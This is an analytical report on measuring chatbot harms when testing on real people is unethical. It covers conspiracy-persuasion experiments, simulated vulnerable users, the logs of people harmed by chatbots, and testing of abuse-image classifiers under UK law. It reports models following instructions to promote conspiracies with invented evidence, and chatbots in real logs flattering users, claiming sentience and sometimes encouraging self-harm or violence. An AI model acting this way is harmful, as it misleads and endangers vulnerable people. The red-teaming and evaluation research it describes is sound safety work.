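*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* reports four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Unlike the Zurich team on Reddit, the researchers asked for consent first. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot then argued for the theory with some of them and against it with the others.

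The chatbot in the first experiment was a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. It raised belief by an average of 13.7 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. One participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour went from 49 to 99. Ordinary GPT-4o had about the same effect in the second experiment.

During debriefing, everyone who had heard arguments for a theory had a second conversation, in which a new copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory was 5.8 points lower after this correction than at the start.

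Researchers can use such a design to measure both quantities that a simulator might predict. The rating straight after the first conversation is an exposed response, and the rating after the correction is closer to a considered judgment. But the correction was also a conversation with a persuasive chatbot, so the later rating is not purely a considered judgment. Belief ended below its starting point, so the correction did more than undo the first conversation's effect. The final rating also came within minutes, so it cannot show whether the correction lasted.

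In the first experiment, before the correction, people who heard arguments for a theory rated their strength 4.11 out of 5, while people who heard arguments against it rated those 3.84. A reward model trained on these ratings would have learned to score the chatbot that misled people higher.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but no worse at refuting them. When asked to promote a theory, it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory while setting out the facts. When it did argue in favour, it could still raise belief by selecting true but misleading facts, which a filter that checks each claim separately would not catch.

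### Pursuing the goal matters more than the technique

The fourth experiment gave four newer models the same instruction to promote the theory and permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
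| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and people believed the theory less afterward. The other three models usually followed their instructions, and belief rose. Among those three, the model with the fewest false claims had the largest effect, though the differences between them are too small to support a firm ranking.

The researchers used the Attempt to Persuade evaluation's method to decide whether a model had argued for the theory. Their results suggest that counting attempts to persuade can identify a chatbot that will not mislead people, at least on this subject. Google DeepMind's count of manipulative techniques did not predict persuasion, but its chatbot was pursuing a hidden goal in both conditions. Together, the experiments suggest that whether a chatbot pursues a harmful goal matters more than how many manipulative techniques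 or falsehoods it uses. A developer who can run only one automated count should probably count attempts.

The conspiracy experiments still covered only a small part of what researchers withhold. The typical conversation lasted five to ten minutes, and the team could correct the false claims immediately. For ethical reasons, it also asked people to write imaginary social media posts instead of real ones. As in the investment experiments, the change in belief was a poor guide to what people would do. After people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 about why a theory was true, their belief in it rose by 23 points, but the share who said they would share a post supporting it rose by about 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

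Some people were also much easier to influence than others. The researchers estimated the gap between what a person would believe after the chatbot argued for the theory and after it argued against it. The gap was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to move. The experiments excluded committed believers and were not designed to recruit people in a crisis, so neither figure applies to the people developers worry about most.

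### Estimating the effect on people with a lot to lose

With results from the other three combinations, a developer might try to calculate the missing one:

real people, harmful = simulated people, harmful + (real people, harmless − simulated people, harmless)

This applies the calibration described earlier to a subject for which there are no human answers. It assumes that the simulation is wrong by the same amount for harmful and harmless subjects.

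Google DeepMind's policy conversations provide a rough test of that kind of assumption. Suppose the company had measured manipulative replies to simulated users in both conditions, but to real people only when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate. In that condition, the simulated rate was 34.2 percentage points too high. Subtracting 34.2 points from the simulated rate of 22.3% in the other condition gives an impossible −11.9%. A proportional correction works better. The rate with real people was 47% of the simulated rate in the first condition, and 47% of 22.3% is 10.5%, fairly close to the actual 8.8% with real people.

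That success involved the same topics, with only the chatbot's instructions changed. Corrections are less likely to carry over between subject areas, because even results from real people did not. In the finance experiments, a chatbot given only a hidden goal increased the share of people who changed sides by 27 percentage points compared with the cards. For supplements, the share fell by 6 points, so a prediction based on the finance result would have been wrong by about 33 points.

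Harmful subjects create another problem for a proportional correction. If a safety-trained model playing the user never agrees to join a terrorist group, the simulated success rate is zero and stays zero after any such correction. Terrorist groups do recruit people, so the true rate for some audiences cannot be zero. A model with its safeguards removed might agree more often, but researchers would have no human answers for checking whether it agreed too often.

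The effect could be smaller than in the harmless experiments, because most people have strong reasons to reject violence and more reason to be careful with their savings than with a $1 bonus. But it could be larger for someone who is lonely or desperate and has talked to the same chatbot for weeks. The available results do not show which of these factors matters more, and the answer probably differs from person to person.

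Rare harms would be hard to measure even if an ethics board allowed the experiment. If 10,101 people received a dangerous message and none acted on it, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, about 300 of a million users would act on it. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 participants with no cases, and many more if only a small minority is vulnerable.

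A developer can still limit how many people are persuaded by reducing how often the chatbot tries to persuade people, and can check those attempts without exposing the public to them. Estimating how the attempts affect the people who receive them requires evidence about those most at risk, either from their past conversations with chatbots or from simulated patients designed to resemble them.

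## Simulated patients and the chat logs of people who were harmed

An untested chatbot could strengthen the delusion of a person in psychosis or encourage a suicidal teenager to die. Debriefing would do little for the person with the delusion, because it works by giving people contrary evidence, and psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that contrary evidence does not change. Consent is also difficult, because psychosis can impair someone's ability to weigh a risk, and a teenager normally needs a parent's permission but may not want the parent to know they are suicidal.

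Researchers do run supervised trials of therapy chatbots. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, mention one in which adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder improved more than people on a waiting list. But a safety test is designed to make the chatbot fail, and developers have to repeat it for every new model. Many people at risk already use chatbots. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, cite an OpenAI figure of 1.2 million people a week who express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT.

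In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate 15 patients with alcohol use disorder, each of which kept a running score for feelings such as hopelessness. In 369 sessions with six AI systems, some of the systems validated delusions or failed to de-escalate a suicidal crisis. The researchers object to using actors as patients because a chatbot's words do not really affect someone who is playing a role, so the test cannot reveal an adverse outcome. But this objection also applies to simulated patients. A simulated patient's hopelessness score rises because a model predicts that a person would feel worse, and that prediction could be wrong.

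### Thirty simulated users and nine chatbots

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called SIM-VAIL. In it, one language model plays a vulnerable user, another is the chatbot under test, and a third scores the chatbot's behaviour.

Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment. Each also has one of six aims:

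- having a belief confirmed
- getting reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something
- relying on the chatbot emotionally
- playing down symptoms
- getting permission or help for a risky action
- glorifying an extreme mental state

Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards a safety failure without directly asking how to commit suicide, violence or a crime. It ended the conversation when it judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten exchanges. It played each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 measures, including one for concerning behaviour overall.

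Scores for concerning behaviour were highest with users in psychosis or mania and lowest with users who had OCD. They rose as conversations went on and were lower with simulated users who had the same aims but no vulnerability. Among the nine chatbots, all from 2024 and 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average at 1.02, almost the minimum. GPT-5 was next lowest at 3.02, and Grok 4 scored highest.

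Much of the risk came from replies that would help most people. Agreeing with someone's account of a bad day at work is usually kind, but agreeing that colleagues are sending coded messages can strengthen a delusion. To test whether one such reply makes later ones worse, the team found the first seriously concerning reply in each of several hundred conversations, replaced it with a safer one and continued the conversation. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than in the original version, a small but lasting effect.

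Scores also depend on the choice of simulated user and judge. When GPT-5 replaced both, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.02, just above the minimum of 1, to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's 3.02, but GPT-5 was scored with the original simulated users and judge, and the other chatbots might also have scored worse with the new ones.

Newer chatbots still fail tests of this kind. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots, including GPT-6.1 Sol, and simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17. The overall failure rate was 43.3%. It fell to 24.9% when a prompt told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and asked it to put safety first. These rates are higher than the per-conversation rates because each scenario had about nine versions and counted as a failure if the chatbot failed any of them.

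Weilnhammer and colleagues state that their profiles are "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients". They designed the profiles to stress-test chatbots, not to reproduce the full variety of patients' behaviour. Their test can therefore show that a certain failure is possible. To estimate how often it would happen with real patients, researchers need to know how closely the simulated users resemble those patients.

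### What clinicians' ratings can check

Researchers can check the automated judge without involving patients by asking clinicians to rate the same replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors to do this. The judge's ratings correlated 0.49 with an individual doctor's, while two doctors' ratings correlated 0.41 with each other. Belli and colleagues, who simulate 100 users with different levels of suicide risk, report much better agreement. On a scale that corrects for chance, clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 and with the judge at 0.77 or more. The researchers attribute part of the better agreement to replacing broad ratings with a series of narrow questions, most of them yes-or-no.

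Checking the simulated users is harder. Researchers usually ask clinicians how realistic the users seem. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simulator trained on data from 516 published psychotherapy cases. Each rater wrote a description of a patient for the simulator to play.

| Simulated users | Who rated them | What the raters saw | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 27 doctors | Single messages with the chatbot's reply | Average of 4.15 out of 5 |
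| Mock and colleagues | Clinicians | Five whole conversations | "Very realistic" in 7 of 12 ratings, "mostly realistic" in 5 |
| Li and colleagues | 30 mental-health professionals and trainees | Patients whom they interviewed for 15 minutes | Average of 4.60 out of 5 |

These ratings are high, but the standard was fairly easy to meet. The 27 doctors judged whether a real person might say a message to a chatbot, without knowing which vulnerability it was supposed to show. A message could therefore score 5 and still be unlike anything a person in mania would write. Only ten of the doctors gave a specialty, none of them psychiatry, and no teenagers rated the simulated teenagers.

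Realism ratings also cannot show what simulated users leave out. If a fifth of distressed people answer a chatbot with a single word and the simulated users never do, every simulated message can still look genuine.

Belli and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that clinicians may judge realism against the wrong setting. Clinicians probably know therapy sessions best, and people tend to be much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. A simulated user could therefore get a high realism rating for talking like a patient in therapy. The team advises caution about its own realism ratings because the right comparison is unclear. The objection applies strongly to SimAI, whose raters conducted therapist-style interviews. Their ratings are good evidence that SimAI could help train clinicians, but weaker evidence that it writes to a chatbot as a patient would.

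Some faults in simulated users are obvious without a clinician. In early versions of VERA-MH, the simulated users wrote several grammatically perfect paragraphs at a time, described their feelings between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers changed the instructions to make the users more realistic.

### Psychometric checks

Li and colleagues also used checks from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. SimAI represents each patient as a network of causes and effects, such as anxiety making it harder to concentrate. One model builds the network from a description of the patient, and another plays the patient. During training, the model playing the patient scores higher when the first model can reconstruct the original network from the conversation.

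The team wanted simulated patients to vary, so it developed two measures of diversity and tested both. Diversity should fall as a patient's description becomes more detailed, because fewer details are left to invent, and it generally did. Ten conversations with ten different patients should also be more diverse than ten with the same patient. One measure ranked such groups correctly every time, and the other did so 79% of the time.

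These results show that the measures detect differences between simulated patients, but the results could have been the same even if no simulated patient resembled a real one. The reconstruction score has a similar limit, since the same model drew the network and looks for it in the conversation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a match between the two networks does not establish that either explains how real patients behave.

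Researchers can instead compare simulated messages with messages that people wrote. The best messages for this comparison would come from people who talked to a chatbot during a similar crisis.

### Conversations that had already done harm

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who had been psychologically harmed by using chatbots, according to the users or their families. In many cases the user and the chatbot had built a delusion together, such as a belief that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or that the chatbot was conscious. The harm had already happened, so nobody had to talk to a dangerous chatbot for the study.

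The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The team read samples and wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a suicidal thought or the chatbot claiming to be sentient. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then applied the codes to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of three researchers 77.9% of the time.

Two researchers also read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. This removed false alarms, but it could not recover messages that the model had missed, such as those that used a euphemism for suicide.

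More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 37.5% the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had great significance. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to express romantic interest.

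The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of suicidal messages, and encouraged or enabled self-harm after 9.9%. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence after a violent message, 33.3% and 17%. The 17% may be a mistake, because it nearly matches the 16.7% of cases in which they discouraged violence.

### Using the logs as a test set

Developers could use such logs to test a new chatbot by giving it a real conversation up to a dangerous point and scoring its next reply. They could not fairly continue with the rest of the log, because the user's next message was a reply to the old chatbot. If the new chatbot had challenged the delusion, the user might have argued, reconsidered or left. To test later replies, developers need a simulated user, but they could at least start the simulation from a real conversation.

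Researchers could also test the simulated user by hiding a person's next message from it and comparing that message with the one it writes. Leakage should be less of a problem than with Milgram's famous experiment, although the company that ran the chatbot may have kept the conversations.

The logs also contain situations that the simulations leave out. They average about 20,600 messages per person, while SIM-VAIL stops after ten exchanges and SAFE-Teen after 20. The median conversation in the logs had 14 messages, so much of the difference comes from people returning repeatedly. One user kept pasting a ritual message into new conversations to bring back the chatbot's personality. VERA-MH could not reproduce this behavior because it treats each conversation as independent.

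In the logs, a user's messages also show their exposed response, such as telling the chatbot that it is sentient. The same person's later report that the conversations harmed them is closer to a considered judgment. Simulators of human judgment can rarely be compared with both kinds of response from one person. But the later report covers the whole experience, so it does not show what the person now thinks of any particular message.

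### Who comes forward

Most of the 19 people came through a support group, news coverage or word of mouth. They, or their families, had to recognise the harm, still have the logs and be willing to share them. Someone who still believes the chatbot is conscious may see no harm to report. The researchers also excluded logs that were not in English or showed no evidence of delusions, so they cannot use the remaining logs to estimate how common delusions are among chatbot users.

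The sample also has no comparison group. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to be sentient or to have feelings. Suppose one user in 10,000 suffers this kind of harm, and 95% of those users see such a claim. If 20% of unharmed users also see one, the risk among users who see the claim is about 1 in 2,100. If 90% of unharmed users see one, the risk is about 1 in 9,500, close to the average. The 19 logs are consistent with both possibilities.

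A company with access to ordinary conversations could find out which is closer to the truth. Moore and colleagues urge companies to share anonymised records, including those of borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, with independent researchers.

For privacy reasons, the researchers will not release the 19 logs in full, so other teams cannot check a simulated patient against the original conversations. The researchers have published their codes and annotation tool, which other teams can apply to their own data. An ethics board approved the study, and participants chose what to share. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, removed identifying details from the logs it passed on, with each person's consent.

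Even with identifying details removed, a long log may contain enough about someone's work, family and beliefs for a friend to recognise them. It may also describe people who never agreed to take part. These are good reasons to keep the logs private, but the logs would be more useful if outside teams could run tests on them in a secure facility without taking copies.

### Simulated and real users on ordinary tasks

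Researchers have plenty of human data for ordinary tasks, so they can measure how much simulated users differ from people on those tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. All of them dealt with the same AI agent.

The simulators were too polite, gave too much information at once and seldom got angry. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% when GPT-4o played the customer. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, so a company relying on simulators could have overestimated its agent's success rate by 14 percentage points. The people were also playing a role, following instructions about what to ask for. Customers who really needed to change a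 flight might have been even less patient.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real conversations about coding and writing. The team had a language model describe how each user behaved, then sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. They calculated the KL divergence between real and simulated users in both directions, using the same measure that Gao and colleagues used for optimised chatbots. Weighting each group by its share of real users gives a high value when behaviour that is common among people is rare in the simulation (missed behaviour). Weighting by the share of simulated users gives a high value when behaviour that is common in the simulation is rare among people (invented behaviour).

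Suppose 30% of real users are curt and 70% are chatty, but only 1% of simulated users are curt. The divergence that measures missed behaviour is 0.78, and the one that measures invented behaviour is 0.31. The first is larger because the simulation's main fault is that it has too few curt users.

The team also used a symmetric measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both sets of users with their average. Two groups of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest on coding, reproduced how people reject a solution and ask for another, but it failed to reproduce their terse, commanding messages and added too many greetings and thanks.

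Many of the simulators resembled one another more than they resembled people. So if a chatbot passes a test with several simulated users based on different models, the results may all depend on unrealistic habits that the simulators share.

Making a simulator more realistic is also difficult. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the faults they had found. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The agent's success rates with the simulator also moved further from its success rates with people.

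Training simulators on real messages may work better. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged simulators by the assistants trained with them. In a study with 283 people, an assistant trained with a role-playing language model won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, about what chance would produce. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. Applying this approach to patients would probably require many more logs than 19 people can provide, and the final comparison would require people in crisis to use the chatbots.

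### How these errors could bias a safety test

If simulated patients are as cooperative as simulated customers, they could make a chatbot look safer than it is. The clearest evidence comes from SAFE-Teen, in which Mock and colleagues copied conversations at key moments and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. When the teenager pushed back against a limit instead of accepting it, failures rose by about 12 percentage points for mental health diagnosis and for help with substance misuse, and by about 10 for advice on medication. When the teenager turned down outside help, failures involving emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points. These figures are for chatbots without the prompt about teenage users.

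Suppose a chatbot fails with 20% of teenagers who accept a limit and 31% of those who push back. If 60% of real teenagers push back, the true failure rate is 26.6%. If only 10% of simulated teenagers push back, the test gives a failure rate of 21.1%.

Simulated users who explain themselves too clearly could also hide failures, because an open statement of suicidal intent is easier to recognise than a hint. The chatbots in SAFE-Teen failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases, with or without the prompt about teenage users. However, for the criteria that the team compared most closely, failure rates depended more on whether the teenager resisted than on how much they disclosed.

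A simulated user's cooperation could also make a chatbot look more dangerous, because a user who accepts every grand claim and builds on it gives a sycophantic chatbot more to agree with. A real person might get bored, argue or stop chatting. In Google DeepMind's policy conversations, the chatbot used manipulative techniques more than twice as often with simulated users as with real people.

SIM-VAIL adds another source of overestimation, because its simulated users deliberately steer the chatbot towards failure. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the risk, since 30 profiles cannot cover everything that patients might say. That is reasonable for the range of failures, because real patients could provoke some that the test never found, but it is less convincing for how often they happen, because most patients are not trying to make the chatbot fail.

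Even on customer service, the simulators erred in different directions. Most general-purpose models made the agent look better than it did with people, but all four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour made it look worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the specialised models' trouble following complex instructions, and warn that their results may not apply to clinical conversations. A developer therefore cannot correct a safety test for vulnerable users by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

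Reporting a separate failure rate for each kind of reply, as SAFE-Teen does, would make the test depend less on how often the simulated users cooperate. If a developer knew how often real teenagers push back, they could weight the two rates accordingly, as in the 26.6% calculation. Companies could estimate that frequency from ordinary conversations, with suitable privacy protection. The developer would still have to assume that chatbots respond to a simulated teenager's resistance as they would to a real teenager's.

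## Classifiers for child abuse imagery and the law on testing them

A classifier for images of child sexual abuse simulates human judgment, because it predicts whether a trained analyst would decide that an image is illegal. The analyst can give the right answer, whereas no clinician can say exactly how a real teenager in crisis would have answered a chatbot. But only a few trained analysts may lawfully look at such images. Almost everyone else, including most of the engineers who build the classifiers, would commit a crime by possessing them.

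Platforms can find copies of known illegal images by comparing uploads with a database, but this does not work for new images. Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the UK regulator Ofcom will require large platforms to detect previously unseen abuse images in publicly shared content. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Platforms will probably use classifiers to comply, and someone will have to test how well the classifiers work.

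### Sending the classifier to the data

NASK, a Polish research institute, works with the hotline Dyżurnet, whose analysts label images that internet users have reported. For *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse materials*, Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024) used those labels without seeing the illegal images. The data stayed on an isolated server. The researchers ran their models there and received only overall results, such as the share of images classified correctly.

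The main test used 7,688 images, of which 4,918 counted as sexually explicit under the analysts' labels. The researchers repeated the training and testing ten times, holding back about 20% of the images each time. Their best initial model agreed with the labels on 89.6% of images, and extra training on other collections raised this to 90.2%.

Unlike most of the other methods, remote evaluation provides human verdicts on the withheld inputs themselves. The overlap condition holds because the analysts are allowed to view images that ordinary raters are not. The researchers never see the images, but this does not affect the measurement of accuracy.

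Being unable to look at the images does matter when researchers want to know why a model fails. An early version of the classifier wrongly flagged photographs of people eating and close-ups of hands. The researchers discovered this with a public collection of everyday photographs, which they could look at. They added such photographs to the training data, and false alarms on that collection fell from 1.6% to 0.8%. They could not look at the illegal images that the classifier missed. They also suspected that some of the analysts' labels were wrong, but could not check.

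A single score can also hide a serious weakness. Only 3% of the people marked in the images were boys, while 45% were girls. Suppose images of boys make up 3% of a test, and a classifier misclassifies half of them and 9% of the rest. Its overall accuracy would still be about 90%. The agency could reveal such a weakness without showing anyone an image by reporting a separate error rate for each of its labels.

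The 90% figure also applies to images that people had reported, nearly two-thirds of which were explicit. Almost everything on an ordinary platform is harmless, so false alarms matter much more there. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.8% of harmless images would flag about 8,000 of a million everyday photographs. Anyone can measure that rate with legal photographs, but measuring how many illegal images a classifier misses requires the restricted data.

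Those data also go out of date. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage increase it quotes implies that there were 13 the year before. A classifier's score on older photographs may not reliably predict its accuracy on such material, so the agency has to keep adding new examples.

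### Splitting the verdict into parts

US law defines child sexual abuse material as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. Developers can therefore build two classifiers, one for apparent age and one for explicitness, and flag an image only when both give a positive result. They can test the age classifier on ordinary photographs of children and the explicitness classifier on legal images of adults, so nobody needs access to illegal images.

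Suppose each classifier finds 90% of what it is looking for. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that the system finds 81% of illegal images. But this assumes that the two classifiers' misses are unrelated. If a and b are their detection rates on illegal images, all we know is that:

a + b − 1 ≤ share of illegal images flagged ≤ the smaller of a and b

With 90% for each, the share is between 80%, if the two classifiers miss different images, and 90%, if they miss the same ones.

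Even that range is too optimistic, because nobody measured either rate on illegal images. Suppose 1% of all images of children are illegal. An age classifier could miss all of them and still find 90% of all images of children by finding 90.9% of the legal ones. The results of the two separate tests are therefore consistent with a system that finds anywhere from none to all of the illegal images. The test data include images with each feature but none with both, so there is no overlap for the combination.

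The Polish study shows that this is a practical problem. Gutfeter and colleagues tested only explicitness, not age estimation, but they tested it on the real data. They also trained a version of the classifier using only legal adult pornography and everyday photographs.

| Training data | Accuracy on legal adult test images | Accuracy on the analysts' images |
|---|---|---|
| The analysts' images | 74.5% | 89.6% |
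| Legal images only | 79.4% | 71.0% |

A developer who had only the legal test would have chosen the wrong classifier, which was almost 19 points worse on the analysts' images. It scored 71% there, not much better than the 64% a program would get by calling every image explicit. Some of the drop probably has causes other than the age of the people shown, because the legal images were frames from videos and the collection used a different definition of pornography.

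Accuracy on age also depends heavily on the test. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in ordinary captioned images from the web. The best one found 93.9% of the images that contained a child but also flagged 35% of those that did not. Another team had reported a detection rate of 99.0% for a similar kind of model, but its test was easier because it did not count drawings of children and used only images of children whose captions contained certain related words.

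### A child wearing glasses

Creţu and colleagues wanted to test a safeguard for models that generate images from text. Removing illegal images from the training data may not be enough, because such models can combine things they learned separately. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend also removing images of children from datasets that include adult sexual content, and several large companies have pledged to follow their recommendations.

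Testing this safeguard directly would mean trying to create illegal images, so the researchers instead tested whether models could produce a child wearing glasses, which also combines a child with a second feature. They chose glasses because such pictures raise no ethical concerns and because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable someone is and whether the person looks like a child.

The team trained models from scratch on two public collections, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images. For each collection, they trained one model on all the images and another on only the images left after an automatic filter removed those it identified as containing children. Online raters then scored how confident they were, from −3 to 3, that each of the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses. They also estimated the child's age.

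A score of 1 or more counted as a success. If a share r of pictures succeeds, the difficulty is the smallest number of attempts n for which:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

For at least a 95% chance of one success, the filtered models needed at most 12 attempts with the smaller collection and 9 with the larger. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 23% per picture, so the filter made the task harder but far from impossible. This was partly because the filter had missed many children, leaving an estimated 9,800 images of them in the smaller collection and 519,000 in the larger. The children in the filtered models' pictures also looked about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight without the filter.

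The filter made almost no difference to the number of attempts for people able to modify the model. To test whether a perfect filter would do better, the researchers used a cartoon character that did not exist when an older model was trained. They could not get the original model to draw the character, but they succeeded with a modified version. They concluded that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps control of its model and none when anyone can download it.

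Even this harmless substitute produced some pictures that the team withheld from paid raters. The pictures were meant to resemble real child actors, and the researchers thought it would be unethical to send them to outsiders without the children's consent, so five internal raters judged them instead.

### Whether the substitute is close enough

The team tested directly whether filtered models can still draw children and found that they can, so that finding does not depend on the substitute. The figure of 12 attempts depends on the substitute, and there are several reasons to doubt it would be the same for illegal images.

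| Property | Child wearing glasses | Illegal images |
|---|---|---|
| Combines a child with a second feature | Yes | Yes |
| The combination itself appears in the training data | Almost certainly | Rarely, if developers remove known examples |
| The second feature is common in the training data | Yes | Depends on whether developers also remove adult sexual content |
| People can easily agree on the second feature | Usually | Less often, since legal definitions vary |
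| A company's other safeguards should respond | No | Yes |

Most of these differences suggest that the glasses test makes the task look too easy. But Creţu and colleagues expect the task to be easier for commercial models than it was for theirs, because companies train on far more data. I would use the 12 only as an estimate of how hard it was to get a child wearing glasses.

The comparison between filtered and unfiltered models is more useful, but it may not carry over exactly to illegal images either. The filter removed most of the examples of children wearing glasses, along with other images of children. A training collection should contain few illegal images to begin with, so filtering might do less to stop a model from generating them than it did to stop it from generating children wearing glasses.

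An authorised agency could measure how good a substitute a legal proxy set is by running 20 classifiers on both the proxy set and the agency's restricted images, then publishing only how closely the two rankings agreed. If they agreed well, other developers could use the proxy set with some confidence, at least for similar classifiers. The two Polish classifiers in the earlier table are a very small test of this kind, and their order on the legal images was the reverse of their order on the restricted ones. A similar check for image generators would require testing whether they produce illegal images, which has been a crime in the UK.

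### Why developers could not test their models

A British developer who tested whether a model would refuse to make an illegal image could have committed an offence if the model complied, because the developer would then have created the image. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) describes this risk. The Home Office minister Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies could not identify when safeguards failed or verify that a fix had worked. According to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, most companies had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods".

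The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to change this. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, gives 29 April 2026 as the date it became law. Section 111 lets a minister create a legal defence for people the government authorises to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The original bill provided for tests involving child sexual abuse material. In November 2025 the government widened the clause to include extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and text such as advice on grooming.

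| Part of the law | Position |
|---|---|
| Power to create the testing defence | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| The defence itself | Requires regulations |
| Authorisation of individual testers | Requires the defence to be in place |
| New offence of making or possessing a tool designed to generate abuse images | Passed, but without a start date in the August 2026 version of the Act |

No regulations creating the defence appear to have been made by early December 2026, so a developer who tested a model without authorisation would be in much the same legal position as before.

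The Act does not name the organisations that may test. AISI expects the government to authorise a small number, such as AI developers and charities, and the Internet Watch Foundation expects bodies like itself to be eligible. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees and make breaches punishable by a fine. AISI and the Home Office plan to consult experts on rules to prevent leaks, limit what testers do and protect their wellbeing, since testers could suffer the same harm as content moderators.

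The researchers in the Polish arrangement need no such defence, because an authorised agency already holds the images and they never receive them. British testers may create new illegal images, so the conditions have to cover how the images are stored and destroyed as well as who sees them.

### What the defence leaves out

The Act's defence covers testing whether a technology can *create* prohibited material but, on a plain reading, not whether a classifier can *recognise* it. A company that builds a classifier to meet Ofcom's new rules would probably still have to send it for testing to an organisation that may lawfully hold the images.

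The two kinds of test are connected, though, because testers of an image generator will probably want a classifier to sort its output. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 pictures, 10 of them illegal, and the classifier flags 90% of the illegal pictures and 0.8% of the legal ones. Authorised staff then have to look at about 89 pictures, 9 illegal and about 80 legal, instead of 10,000. But they miss one illegal picture, and they cannot estimate how many they are missing unless they know the classifier's error rate on this generator's output or check a random sample of the unflagged pictures.

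The Act also permits testing but does not require it. When the government announced the change, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted it to go further. Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quoted a statement calling for "a mandatory duty for AI developers to use this provision".

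The campaigners have a good argument, because careful developers are the most likely to volunteer for testing and their models may need it least. But if every developer had to run its own tests, many more companies would be creating and storing illegal images. A duty to submit models to a few authorised testers would avoid most of that risk. Still, AISI accepts that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that people can download and run themselves.

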